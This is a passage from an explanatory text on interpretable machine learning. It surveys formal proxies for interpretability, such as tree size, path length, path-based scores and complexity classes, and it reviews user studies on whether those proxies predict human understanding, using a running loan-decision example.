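On six real datasets, the regional trees agreed with their networks on 88 to 91 percent of cases, averaging 89 percent. Wu and colleagues call perfect agreement "actually undesirable". If the trees always agreed with the network, they could replace it. The network is worth keeping only if it does better than the trees on some of the cases where they disagree. A stronger penalty can raise agreement to nearly 100 percent, but the network then loses accuracy and performs about as well as ordinary trees fitted to each region.

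If trees have a fidelity of 89 percent to a network, either model could be right in the 11 percent of cases where they disagree. Suppose the network is right on about 90 percent of loans and the trees on about 86 percent. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, so the disputed loans must consist of 7.5 percent of all loans where the network is right and 3.5 percent where the trees are. The network would then be wrong for about one in three applicants in the disputed group. A lender should measure this split on past loans before keeping the network.

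The lender can also treat cases where the tree and the network disagree as unexplained, much like deferred ones. The remaining 89 percent would still have weaker explanations than deferral provides. When a deferral model uses its tree to make a prediction, the tree's path is the computation that produced it. The tree for a regularized network is a surrogate, so its path may not reflect how the network reached its prediction, even where the two agree.

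## Formal definitions of interpretability used as proxies

Training software cannot measure how well a doctor understands a model, so in tree regularization Wu and colleagues penalised a network for the average number of questions needed to reach a prediction in a decision tree that imitates it. Most research on interpretable models relies on a proxy like this. Several are in common use, and two sensible proxies can give different answers about which of two models is easier to understand.

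### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a person can understand. Anyone who calls a model interpretable is then making a claim about people. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing the claim into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real people on the real task. A lender could give loan officers the tree and count how many wrongful refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help.
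- Human-grounded evaluation puts real people on a simplified task. Volunteers with no experience of lending could look at the tree and an invented applicant and predict the output, or work out which answers would have to change to turn a refusal into an approval.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal quantity, such as the number of leaves, and treats a lower value as better.

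The third level takes by far the least time and money, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formal proxy most appropriate once someone has validated it with people. A new algorithm that finds trees with half as many leaves counts as progress in interpretability only if earlier experiments showed that people understand smaller trees better. They make exceptions for early-stage methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

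Without such experiments, they write, researchers fall back on "you'll know it when you see it". That may be enough to tell a short rule list from a large neural network, but it doesn't help decide whether a model that uses five features is easier to understand than one that compares each applicant with five past borrowers.

### Counting the parts of a model

Most formal proxies for interpretability are counts. For a decision tree, researchers often use the depth, the mean number of questions per applicant (mean path length) or the number of leaves, which equals the number of if-then rules in the tree. They may also count the distinct features (facts about applicants) that the tree uses, in total or along one path. Another proxy is the operation count, the number of elementary steps a program takes to produce one output.

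For a linear model, the standard measure is the number of non-zero coefficients. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) also lists the overall size of the coefficients, which depends on the units of the inputs. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the coefficient on income becomes a thousand times larger, but every prediction stays the same.

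Guidotti and colleagues, like Lipton, distinguish between following how a model decides one case (local complexity) and understanding the whole model (global complexity). The two can differ greatly. For example, a model that finds the five most similar past borrowers and takes a majority vote has a local complexity of 5, but its global complexity is the number of borrowers on file, which might be 100,000.

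Slack, Friedler and colleagues introduced operation count in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) to measure trees, logistic regression and neural networks in the same unit. Their software counts three operations for each question in a tree: fetching a value, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and comparing the value with the threshold. The leaf adds two more, so an answer at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. Among trees, the count depends only on path length, so it provides no further information. Across types of model, it can mislead because it gives a multiplication the same weight as a comparison. Most people would find it harder to multiply −218 by 0.2 than to check whether −218 is below −80. However, Slack and colleagues also tally arithmetic and yes/no operations separately.

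Now suppose a lender must choose between two equally accurate trees. The wide tree asks every applicant about missed payments, then debt, then loan size, with different cut-offs on different branches. The long tree first asks whether the applicant has repaid an earlier loan from the same lender, and approves the 70 percent who have. Everyone else moves on to missed payments, then debt, loan size and length of employment. The second question settles 10 percent of all applicants, the third 10 percent, the fourth 5 percent and the fifth the last 5 percent. The long tree's mean path length is

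$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 1.65$$

| Measure | Wide tree | Long tree | Simpler tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 | 6 | Long |
| Depth | 3 | 5 | Wide |
| Mean path length | 3 | 1.65 | Long |
| Distinct features in the whole tree | 3 | 5 | Wide |
| Distinct features per path, on average | 3 | 1.65 | Long |
| Operations on the longest path | 11 | 17 | Wide |
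| Operations on average | 11 | 7 | Long |

Which column matters depends on the reader's job. An employee who explains decisions to applicants would probably prefer the long tree, because most of its explanations take one sentence. A regulator who has to approve every kind of data the lender collects would prefer the wide one.

Mean path length also depends on who applies. If the lender opens in a new region where 60 percent of applicants reach the fifth question and each of the four earlier questions settles 10 percent, the long tree's mean path length rises to 4. The tree is the same, but by this measure it is now the harder of the two.

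Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, found such disagreements on real data. They trained 500 trees on each of three datasets, with a minimum accuracy for each, and 250 neural networks on a fourth, and explained the networks with small local trees. They compared four measures: mean path length, distinct features per path, number of nodes and number of features used. For each pair of measures, they took the model that was best on one and looked up its rank on the other, and some of these models ranked very badly.

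Lage and colleagues also computed each measure on just a few inputs, to imitate a study in which people have time for only a few cases. The right measure computed on a few inputs could pick better models than the wrong measure computed precisely. They take this as a reason to ask people about a few examples instead of optimising a convenient formula. Because the simulations used one formula in place of human judgement, they show that the choice of proxy matters but not which proxy is right.

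### Scoring the steps that lead to a model

People usually read a model piece by piece, a tree from the top question down and a linear model one coefficient at a time. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, base their definition of interpretability on this process. They first choose what counts as a step, such as splitting one leaf of a tree or changing one coefficient of a linear model. An interpretable path is a sequence of models, each one step from the previous one, that starts with the simplest model and ends with the one a person wants to understand.

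Their example uses measurements of 50 iris flowers of two species. Two trees sort the flowers by the length and width of their petals. Both trees have three splits and a depth of 2, and both misclassify two flowers, so the usual counts cannot separate them. The trees they pass through on the way are different:

| Splits so far | Errors on the way to the first tree | Errors on the way to the second tree |
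|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 13 | 9 |

A reader who stops after the top question of the second tree already has a fairly good rule. The top question of the first tree is a poor rule until the other two splits correct it. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore score a path by adding up the costs of all the models along it:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k\, c(m_k)$$

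Here $m_k$ is the model after $k$ steps, $c(m_k)$ is its cost (in this case, its number of errors), and $\gamma$ sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. A model's score is the lowest score of any path to it, and a lower score means a more interpretable model. At $\gamma = 1$ the second tree scores 9. The first scores 13, because adding its last two splits in the other order would give 7, 5 and 2 errors, a worse path.

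When $\gamma$ is very large, the last steps dominate the score, so the shortest path scores best and the score is effectively a count of splits or coefficients. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the first step dominates, which favours models that a greedy method could build. For the iris trees, the first tree's score is 58 percent higher than the second's at $\gamma = 0.5$ (4.75 against 3) but only 6 percent higher at $\gamma = 10$ (2,470 against 2,340).

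A longer explanation can even score better than a shorter one. In another example, the best linear model predicts a child's age as 2.12 times rescaled height minus 0.94 times rescaled weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Introducing the weight term first gives a model that predicts a lower age for heavier children. Its error is 4.74, more than twice the error of ignoring both measurements (2.04). Introducing height first gives errors of 1.13 and 0.25, which sum to 1.38. A three-step path starts with a smaller coefficient of 1.70 on height, adds the weight term, and then corrects the height coefficient to 2.12. Its errors are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.25, which sum to 1.28, so it scores better than the two-step path at $\gamma = 1$.

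With a score for interpretability, researchers can plot the lowest error achievable at each score. Bertsimas and colleagues call this trade-off the price of interpretability. The successive versions of the second iris tree illustrate it at $\gamma = 1$:

| Splits | Interpretability score | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 2 |

Reducing the errors from four to two raises the score by 5. An optimisation program covering every tree up to depth 2 found none with two errors and a score below 9.

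Bertsimas and colleagues trace the curve by minimising the final model's loss plus $\lambda$ times its score, for many values of $\lambda$. As with penalties for deferral, this can miss some models on the curve. The two-split tree beats the one-split tree only if $\lambda$ is below 1/3 and the three-split tree only if $\lambda$ is above 1/2, so no value of $\lambda$ selects it. A lender who wants the best score with at most three errors would have to set the error limit directly.

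The method seems most useful for revising a model that people already know. Bertsimas and colleagues started with a model that predicted average test scores in Californian schools using only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. In four steps, they added district income, reduced the coefficient on lunches to account for it, and added the share of English learners and spending per pupil. The error fell from 0.122 to 0.097, close to the lowest possible value of 0.095, and someone who knew the old model could follow each change.

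Bertsimas and colleagues did not test whether poor intermediate models confuse people. Such models probably would not confuse people about a lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. That rule is easy to grasp, but every path to its four-leaf decision tree begins with a split that gets half the cases wrong.

The score also mixes accuracy with ease of understanding. If the lender applies the same printed tree to noisier data, the tree makes more errors at every step and so counts as less "interpretable", although it is just as easy to read. This is harmless when comparing trees on one dataset, but scores cannot be compared across different problems.

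### Interpretability as the cost of answering questions

Computer scientists have proposed a definition with no counting of parts. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its outputs more easily. They consider models whose features and outputs are all yes/no, and their main questions are of this kind:

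- Smallest change: how few features would have to change to reverse this output?
- Sufficiency check: do these particular features settle the output, whatever the values of the others?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of features that settles it?
- Counting: with some features fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"?

For each question, they determine how the computing time grows in the worst case. If the question belongs to an easier complexity class for one type of model than for another, the first type is more interpretable with respect to that question. The comparison relies on standard conjectures, such as P ≠ NP.

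| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Sufficiency check | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. "Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for the other entries. They think $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

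The smallest change that reverses the output is easy to find in a tree. An algorithm can count, for each leaf with the opposite output, how many answers on its path differ from the applicant's, and take the lowest count. In a linear model, it can flip features one at a time, starting with the one that most strongly supports the current output, until the output changes. A network has no such shortcut in general, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

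For a linear model, ranking the features also gives a smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a scorecard approves anyone with at least 6 points and gives 5 for no missed payments, 3 for low debt, 2 for an old account and 1 for owning a home. For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the first alone guarantees only 5 points, but the first two guarantee 8, so they are a smallest sufficient reason for the approval.

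Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard for trees. The path to a leaf is always sufficient, but it may not be the smallest reason. If a tree splits on the age of the account and then refuses anyone with high debt on both branches, the path contains two facts, but high debt alone is enough. A set of features is sufficient if no leaf compatible with their values has the other output. A computer can check this easily for one set, but 30 features form about a billion sets.

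The hardness result is about deep trees and hardly matters for trees that people can read. The smallest reason never contains more features than the path does, so with 30 features and a depth of 3, a computer has to check only about 4,500 sets. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines the conditions under which a computer can efficiently explain trees, rule lists and similar models.

Counting the inputs that a model approves is harder for linear models than for decision trees. A leaf at depth 3 covers one eighth of all possible inputs, so a computer can count a tree's approvals by adding up the inputs covered by its approving leaves. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of coefficients that reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues add that this count is fast when the coefficients are small whole numbers, as in most scorecards. For other linear models, a computer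 can quickly approximate the count, but it can't do so for neural networks if standard conjectures hold.

Decision diagrams therefore beat networks on all four questions, and linear models beat networks on three, in line with common opinion. Neither simple type beats the other overall. Barceló and colleagues also use a finer analysis of the smallest-change question to separate shallow networks from deep ones, for example networks with 6 layers from networks with 36.

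The ranking depends on whether someone wants to understand one decision or the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study the smallest set of features that determines a model's output for every possible input. Finding this set takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is coNP-complete for a linear model. This reverses the result for single decisions.

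The reversal in trees occurs because a whole model has only one minimal set of features, as Bassan and colleagues prove, while a single decision can have a huge number of equally small reasons. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, the approval of an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 such reasons, one for each choice of ten. A computer can find the minimal set for a whole model by starting with all the features and dropping any that aren't needed, in any order. For a tree, checking whether a feature is needed only requires comparing pairs of leaves with different outputs.

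In a linear model, it is hard to check whether a feature can ever change a decision. Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for each of three conditions and 1 point for a fourth, and approves anyone with at least 8. The first three conditions give 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, never 7, so the fourth can never change a decision. If the threshold is 9, the fourth condition decides the outcome for everyone with 8 points from the first three. With many uneven coefficients, finding out whether some combination falls just below the threshold is a version of the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast general solution. The example also shows a flaw in sparsity as a measure, since both scorecards have four non-zero coefficients but the first one's decisions depend on only three features.

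Other researchers have varied the questions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers statements such as "you would have been refused even if your debt had been lower", and again finds that the questions are easier to answer for decision diagrams and linear models than for neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds the requirement that explanations involve only realistic inputs. If a neural network determines which inputs are realistic, many of the questions become as hard to answer for a simple model as for a network. The lender could therefore lose the advantage of a tree by adding the reasonable requirement that the smallest change to an application produce one that somebody might submit.

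Barceló and colleagues call their definition a formal proxy and do not claim that it is the right notion of interpretability. One limitation is that it measures computing time relative to the size of the model. An exact tree for parity on twenty switches has over a million leaves, but it belongs to the "interpretable" class because a computer can find the smallest change in time proportional to that size. A small network can compute the same function, and answering the same question about it by trying all million or so switch settings would take roughly as much work. The definition compares a tree with a network of similar size, but a lender usually compares models that do the same job.

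The definition also concerns what a computer can find out about a model. That matters to a lender who wants software to produce correct reasons for thousands of refusals without anyone having to read the model. The applicants might still not understand those reasons.

### Whether the features mean anything

The spam filter described by Renftle and colleagues was simple, but its users learned nothing from it because it relied on a number they did not understand. Path scores, complexity classes and counts of leaves all miss this problem, since none of them changes if the lender renames "debt" as "component 7". To avoid it, Guidotti and colleagues measure complexity only if every feature has a meaning that is clear to the user without further explanation. For images or text, somebody first has to construct such features, as the designers of concept bottleneck models do with wing colours and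 bone spurs.

The precondition depends on the reader as much as on the model. One of the features in Guidotti and colleagues' medical example is the diffusion capacity of the lungs, which a lung specialist knows well and most patients have never heard of.

The number of parts a model has also depends on what the reader knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the psychological term "cognitive chunk" for a unit that a person handles as a whole. A long list of diagnoses may be a single chunk, "neurological disorder", to a doctor and a dozen separate items to someone else. For a TREPAN tree, the better measure of complexity could be the number of questions or the number of conditions inside them, depending on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. In that case, minimising size would favour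 a model they like less.

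## Do the formal measures predict what people understand?

In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, 2019). Since then, researchers have timed people as they read models, counted their mistakes and asked which models they prefer. The results depend a good deal on which of these the researchers measured.

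### Size and depth

In an early test in 2011, Huysmans and colleagues gave business students decision trees, rules and decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid. The students had never used such models. With larger models, they answered more slowly, made more mistakes and felt less confident. They did best with the tables.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, looked only at decision trees. In their survey, 52 people answered all 98 questions, and another 17 answered only the first group. Most were computer science students or data-mining researchers. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and fish by asking whether they had a backbone, laid eggs and so on. They had about 3 to 11 leaves. People used them for four main tasks:

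| Task | Average time (seconds) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 | 97.6 |
| Say which facts would have to change to put the animal in another class | 27.3 | 87.7 |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 | 96.0 |
| Find the unusual property of a few animals in a class | 25.9 | 72.8 |

The second task took longer partly because it required more mouse clicks, but people also made more mistakes on it. A loan officer who can follow a decision tree to a refusal may therefore still struggle to tell the applicant what would have led to an approval.

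Piltaver and colleagues found that how far down the tree a person had to read mattered more than the number of leaves or branches per node. They compared each person's answers to questions that differed only in this depth. On the classification task, the deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them as harder in 16. Depth did not affect accuracy, probably because the task was so easy that almost everyone answered correctly.

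This supports measures based on paths over measures based on the whole tree, at least for people who handle one case at a time. In the previous section's example, an employee would probably work faster with the long tree, which settles most applications with one question, even though its depth is 5. Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted sum of leaf depths, which is close to mean path length, as a better measure of comprehensibility. Their trees were all small, however, so the survey can't show at what size people can no longer follow a tree.

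Slack and colleagues tested their measure, the operation count (the number of elementary steps a model needs to produce an output), on 1,000 people. As the count rose, people predicted the models' outputs less accurately. They were also less accurate with neural networks than with trees or logistic regression, as most researchers would expect.

### New concepts and page layout

Two sets of rules can have the same length but differ in how many new ideas a reader has to learn. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested the effect of this difference with rules about invented aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Some rules predicted which foods an alien would like in a given situation, and others which medicine would suit its symptoms.

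The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions reappeared, and how many newly defined concepts the rules contained. A loan rule might define a "thin file" as an account less than a year old with no earlier loans. The rules can then use that name or spell out both conditions each time. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would make it wrong. The researchers recorded their speed, their accuracy and how hard they found each question.

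New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in both settings and on all three tasks. This is a problem for existing proxies, since some algorithms for learning rules use repetition as a sign of poor interpretability, and a plain count of rules doesn't include new concepts. It also qualifies the idea that grouping facts into "cognitive chunks" makes a model easier to follow. People remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only because they already know the three agencies, whereas the participants had to learn their concepts during the experiment.

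Layout can matter even when the content stays the same. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, recruited 338 people online and gave them 18 rules that predicted the risk of a made-up disease from the levels of minerals in the body. Some saw the rules as ordinary text, while others saw them in a table with one column per mineral, so that all the conditions on calcium, for example, lined up.

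People who read the rules as text took over 40 seconds on average to find the most common prediction for a patient. Those with the table took about 19 seconds less, and both groups were nearly always right. The aligned layouts also saved between 7 and 11 seconds on a harder task, finding the typical mineral levels of high-risk patients. All the layouts had the same number of rules, conditions and features, so none of the formal measures could have predicted the difference. A lender might gain more from printing its rules in columns than from deleting a few of them.

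### People who prefer longer explanations

In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they thought the rules were too short. They preferred explanations that gave a weight to every fact about the patient. Lage and colleagues cite a 1999 report by Lavrač of doctors who preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

How well people know a subject may partly determine whether they find larger or smaller models easier to understand. In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of models. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models more comprehensible for data on labour negotiations, a subject they probably knew something about, but favoured smaller ones for data on contact lenses, which they probably knew less well. Piltaver and colleagues summarise the same study as evidence that complexity makes models less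 understandable, but only the contact lens result supports that.

Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 258 paid online crowdworkers. Each worker saw pairs of rules, usually one short and one long, and said which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and brown spores. In most pairs, the two rules had similar accuracy and covered similar numbers of examples.

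The researchers measured how strongly people's preference for a rule correlated with its length, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people always preferred longer rules. The correlation was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms, 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for rules about traffic accidents and films. People did not clearly prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

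Some of this preference may come from a misreading of "and". Inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party includes more people than inviting only friends, but each "and" in a rule narrows the group it covers. When the researchers added screening questions about this to the entry quiz and repeated the experiment with new workers, the figure fell to about zero for cities and 0.28 for mushrooms. The harder quiz also excluded 44 percent of people for mushrooms, up from 13 percent, so the remaining workers may have been more careful readers in general.

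In another experiment, workers saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. They tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions but ignored the number of films. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52 percent of 995 films and the longer one for 53 percent of 55 films. The extra percentage point means almost nothing with so few films. Longer rules usually cover fewer cases and can fit them more closely by chance, so people who see both figures may favour long rules because of differences in accuracy that arose by chance.

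This is consistent with the finding that people read small models faster, because the crowdworkers judged the rules without applying them. Checking four facts about a mushroom surely takes longer than checking one. A lender that needs its staff to accept a model may want longer explanations than a lender that needs its staff to process applications quickly.

### Measuring people during the search

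If no formula reliably matches human understanding, a researcher can test people while choosing the model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues did this by timing how long people took to work out a model's output. For a model $M$ and an input $x$, the score is

$$\text{score}(x, M) = \max\{0,\; T_{\max} - T(x, M)\}$$

where $T(x, M)$ is the average response time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap that limits the effect of very slow answers. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that people read in 15 seconds scores 45. The model's overall score is the average over a sample of inputs. The formula has no term for correct answers, so a tree that people quickly misread would also score well.

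Each score requires a user study, and nobody could run one for 500 trees. The method therefore chooses which trees to test:

1. Train many different models and keep those that meet a minimum accuracy.
2. Give people a quiz on one of them and record their times.
3. Predict the times for untested models from their similarity to the tested ones, with a margin of uncertainty for each prediction.
4. Subtract the margin from each predicted time, and test the model with the lowest result next.
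5. Repeat from step 3, and finally choose the best model tested.

Suppose the predicted time is 14 seconds for one tree, give or take 1, and 16 seconds for another, give or take 5. Subtracting the margins of error gives 13 and 11, so people take a quiz on the second tree. Its predicted time is longer, but the prediction is so uncertain that the tree could turn out to be much faster.

The method can work with only a few inputs per quiz because, as the simulations in the previous section suggested, a rough measurement of the right quantity can be better than an exact measurement of something else. A small sample adds random error, which shrinks as more people answer, but more precision doesn't correct for measuring the wrong quantity. In the simulations, the four formulas also disagreed in a very different pattern on an artificial dataset than on the three real ones, so a researcher who compares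 proxies only on artificial data could easily pick a poor one.

The researchers then asked a group of machine learning specialists to take the quizzes. One search was for a tree that separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and another for a tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Response times fell over ten rounds in both searches. Practice explains only a little of this, because a person who took the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster.

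The search on the mushroom data ended with trees that had few nodes and short paths, and the search on the income data ended with trees that used few features. The search method had no access to these counts, so the best formula appears to vary between datasets. But in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues ran each search only once with people, and they describe the result as a trend. A lender could not choose a formula for loan data from so little evidence. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (2023) also tries to replace fixed formulas. It uses a model of users' comprehension to help build trees, and reports that people understood these trees better on data about Crohn's disease.

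### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

Someone who can predict what a model will do may still make poor decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues examined this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its outputs.

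People were best at predicting the model's output when they could see a formula with two features, but they did not follow the model's advice more closely than people shown the other versions. Those who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The two-feature formula would have clearly scored best on a test of simulatability, but the test would not have revealed this problem with mistakes.

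Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly compared a proxy task with a real decision in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal and was right 75 percent of the time. In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of whom could see the AI's advice.

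For half of the meals, the AI explained its answers by showing four photographs of meals it classed as similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer (%) | Judging the meal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the AI more when it showed examples | 58 | 35 |
| People who preferred the AI that showed examples | 62 | 37 |
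| Correct answers with examples when the AI was wrong | 40 | 63 |
| Correct answers with ingredients when the AI was wrong | 41 | 48 |

People's preferences reversed between the two experiments. They scored the same with both kinds of explanation on the proxy task, which was to predict the AI's answer. When they judged the meals themselves, the examples helped them catch far more of the AI's mistakes, but they still trusted the list of ingredients more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the AI's advice when making their own decision.

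A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had on the proxy task.

The reversal recurred when the researchers repeated both experiments, but it concerns only two kinds of explanation for one task. People doing the proxy task also happened to prefer the examples, which were better for catching mistakes. However, the proxy task's scores and the ratings people gave after making real decisions would have misled a designer.

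The explanations did improve decisions somewhat. People judged 46 percent of meals correctly without the AI, 68 percent with its advice alone and 74 percent with advice and an explanation. The AI alone would have scored 75 percent, so people using it did no better than the AI by itself.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Researchers also use faithfulness scores as a proxy for understanding, assuming that a more faithful explanation teaches people more about the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree.

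Each participant saw a jagged curve made of 200 points. The researchers had added a peak or a valley 30 points long somewhere in it, and a simulated AI labelled the curve "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. The rest of the curve had random bumps of similar size, so people could not easily find the peak or valley by eye. A coloured band, also 30 points long, marked the part that the AI had supposedly used. For some people the band covered the peak or valley exactly, and for others the researchers had moved it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it did.

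Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Share of the band in the right place (%) | Average correct predictions (%) | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

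An explanation that was 70 percent correct was nearly useless, and reducing its correctness further had little effect. The difference between 100 and 85 percent could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show whether small improvements near the top of the scale help people. Developers of explanation methods often compete over such improvements.

Of the 51 people who saw a perfect explanation, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the answers correctly, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two found no pattern, though some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to put this into words. A lender that relied on prediction tests alone could conclude that its staff understood the model even though they would give applicants the wrong reasons.

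Asking people whether they understand would be a worse measure. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, about four in ten people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, even though predictions in those groups were close to guesswork. In the group given a perfect explanation, 59 percent agreed. People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their actual scores only in that group, and only moderately.

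Baer and colleagues also review earlier studies with images, including one by Colin and colleagues that found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a model's output. Those studies compared explanation methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden a real effect. Baer and colleagues avoided this by changing only the position of the band. But real explanations go wrong in other ways, such as by highlighting scattered points. Also, because everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, it is unclear whether the displaced bands merely failed to help or drew people away from the right place.

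Prediction tests become harder to interpret when people read a surrogate. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fit decision trees and linear models as surrogates for neural networks that play video games. Participants in their user study see a moment from a game together with the surrogate, and predict what the player will do next. If the surrogate matches the network on 80 percent of moments, a person who reads it perfectly is wrong about the network on the other 20 percent. The score measures only how readable the surrogate is if the surrogate's move counts as the right answer. If the network's move counts instead, the score also depends on fidelity, so a low score could mean that the surrogate is confusing or that it is a bad copy.

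### Students, crowdworkers and invented rules

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowdworkers, and experience can make a large difference. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to find an unusual property in a tree, data-mining experts were right 89 percent of the time and students 64 percent. The two groups did equally well when checking statements against a tree. A study that uses only students could therefore rank two models correctly for simple tasks but exaggerate how hard people would find more demanding tasks.

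Lage and colleagues first tried their search on Amazon's crowdwork platform, but workers' response times varied so much that comparing models would have cost too much. A smaller group, in which each person took many quizzes, gave more consistent results. The researchers recommend testing the people who will use the model, because they should know the task better and be more patient than crowdworkers.

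The invented material makes it much more likely that a correct answer comes from the model or its explanation rather than a guess. In a pilot study, Yuan and colleagues used rules about diabetes with features such as age and body mass index, and found that people could guess the answers without reading the rules closely, so they replaced the features with minerals. Aliens and random curves serve the same purpose.

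Loan officers and doctors use what they know about their subject to judge a model. The physicians who examined Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree noticed a suspicious pattern because they knew that nail infections do not protect people from diabetes. People given an invented rule about aliens have no such knowledge, so they can't notice a similar problem. Experiments with invented rules therefore don't test whether a readable model helps experts spot suspicious patterns, which is one of the main reasons for wanting one. They also leave out the knowledge that may lead experts to reject short explanations.

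The sessions were also short. People spent an average of 7 minutes predicting the AI's answers about meals and 10 minutes judging the meals themselves, and half of the participants in the experiment with curves finished in just over 12 minutes. A loan officer might use the same tree every day for a year. Some difficulties, such as an unfamiliar layout or a term like "thin file", would probably fade with practice. The difficulty of following a long path seems more likely to last, because even an experienced officer has to check each fact about each new applicant.

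## Choosing a proxy task that tracks the real goal

A quick proxy task can give misleading results. In one study, people preferred one kind of explanation when predicting an AI's answers about meals and another when judging the meals themselves. But testing every method on every real task would take far too long, so researchers need to know which proxy tasks suit which real tasks.

### A table of tasks and methods

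Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting this knowledge in a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measurement in each cell of how well the method worked on the task. One cell might record how much a decision tree less than four questions deep helped American doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

Once researchers had filled in enough cells, software could estimate the others in the way that film sites predict which films a customer will like. It would give each task $i$ a few numbers $t_{ik}$ for what the task requires, and each method $j$ matching numbers $m_{jk}$ for what the method provides. It would choose these numbers so that the predicted performance

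$$p_{ij} \approx \sum_k t_{ik}\, m_{jk}$$

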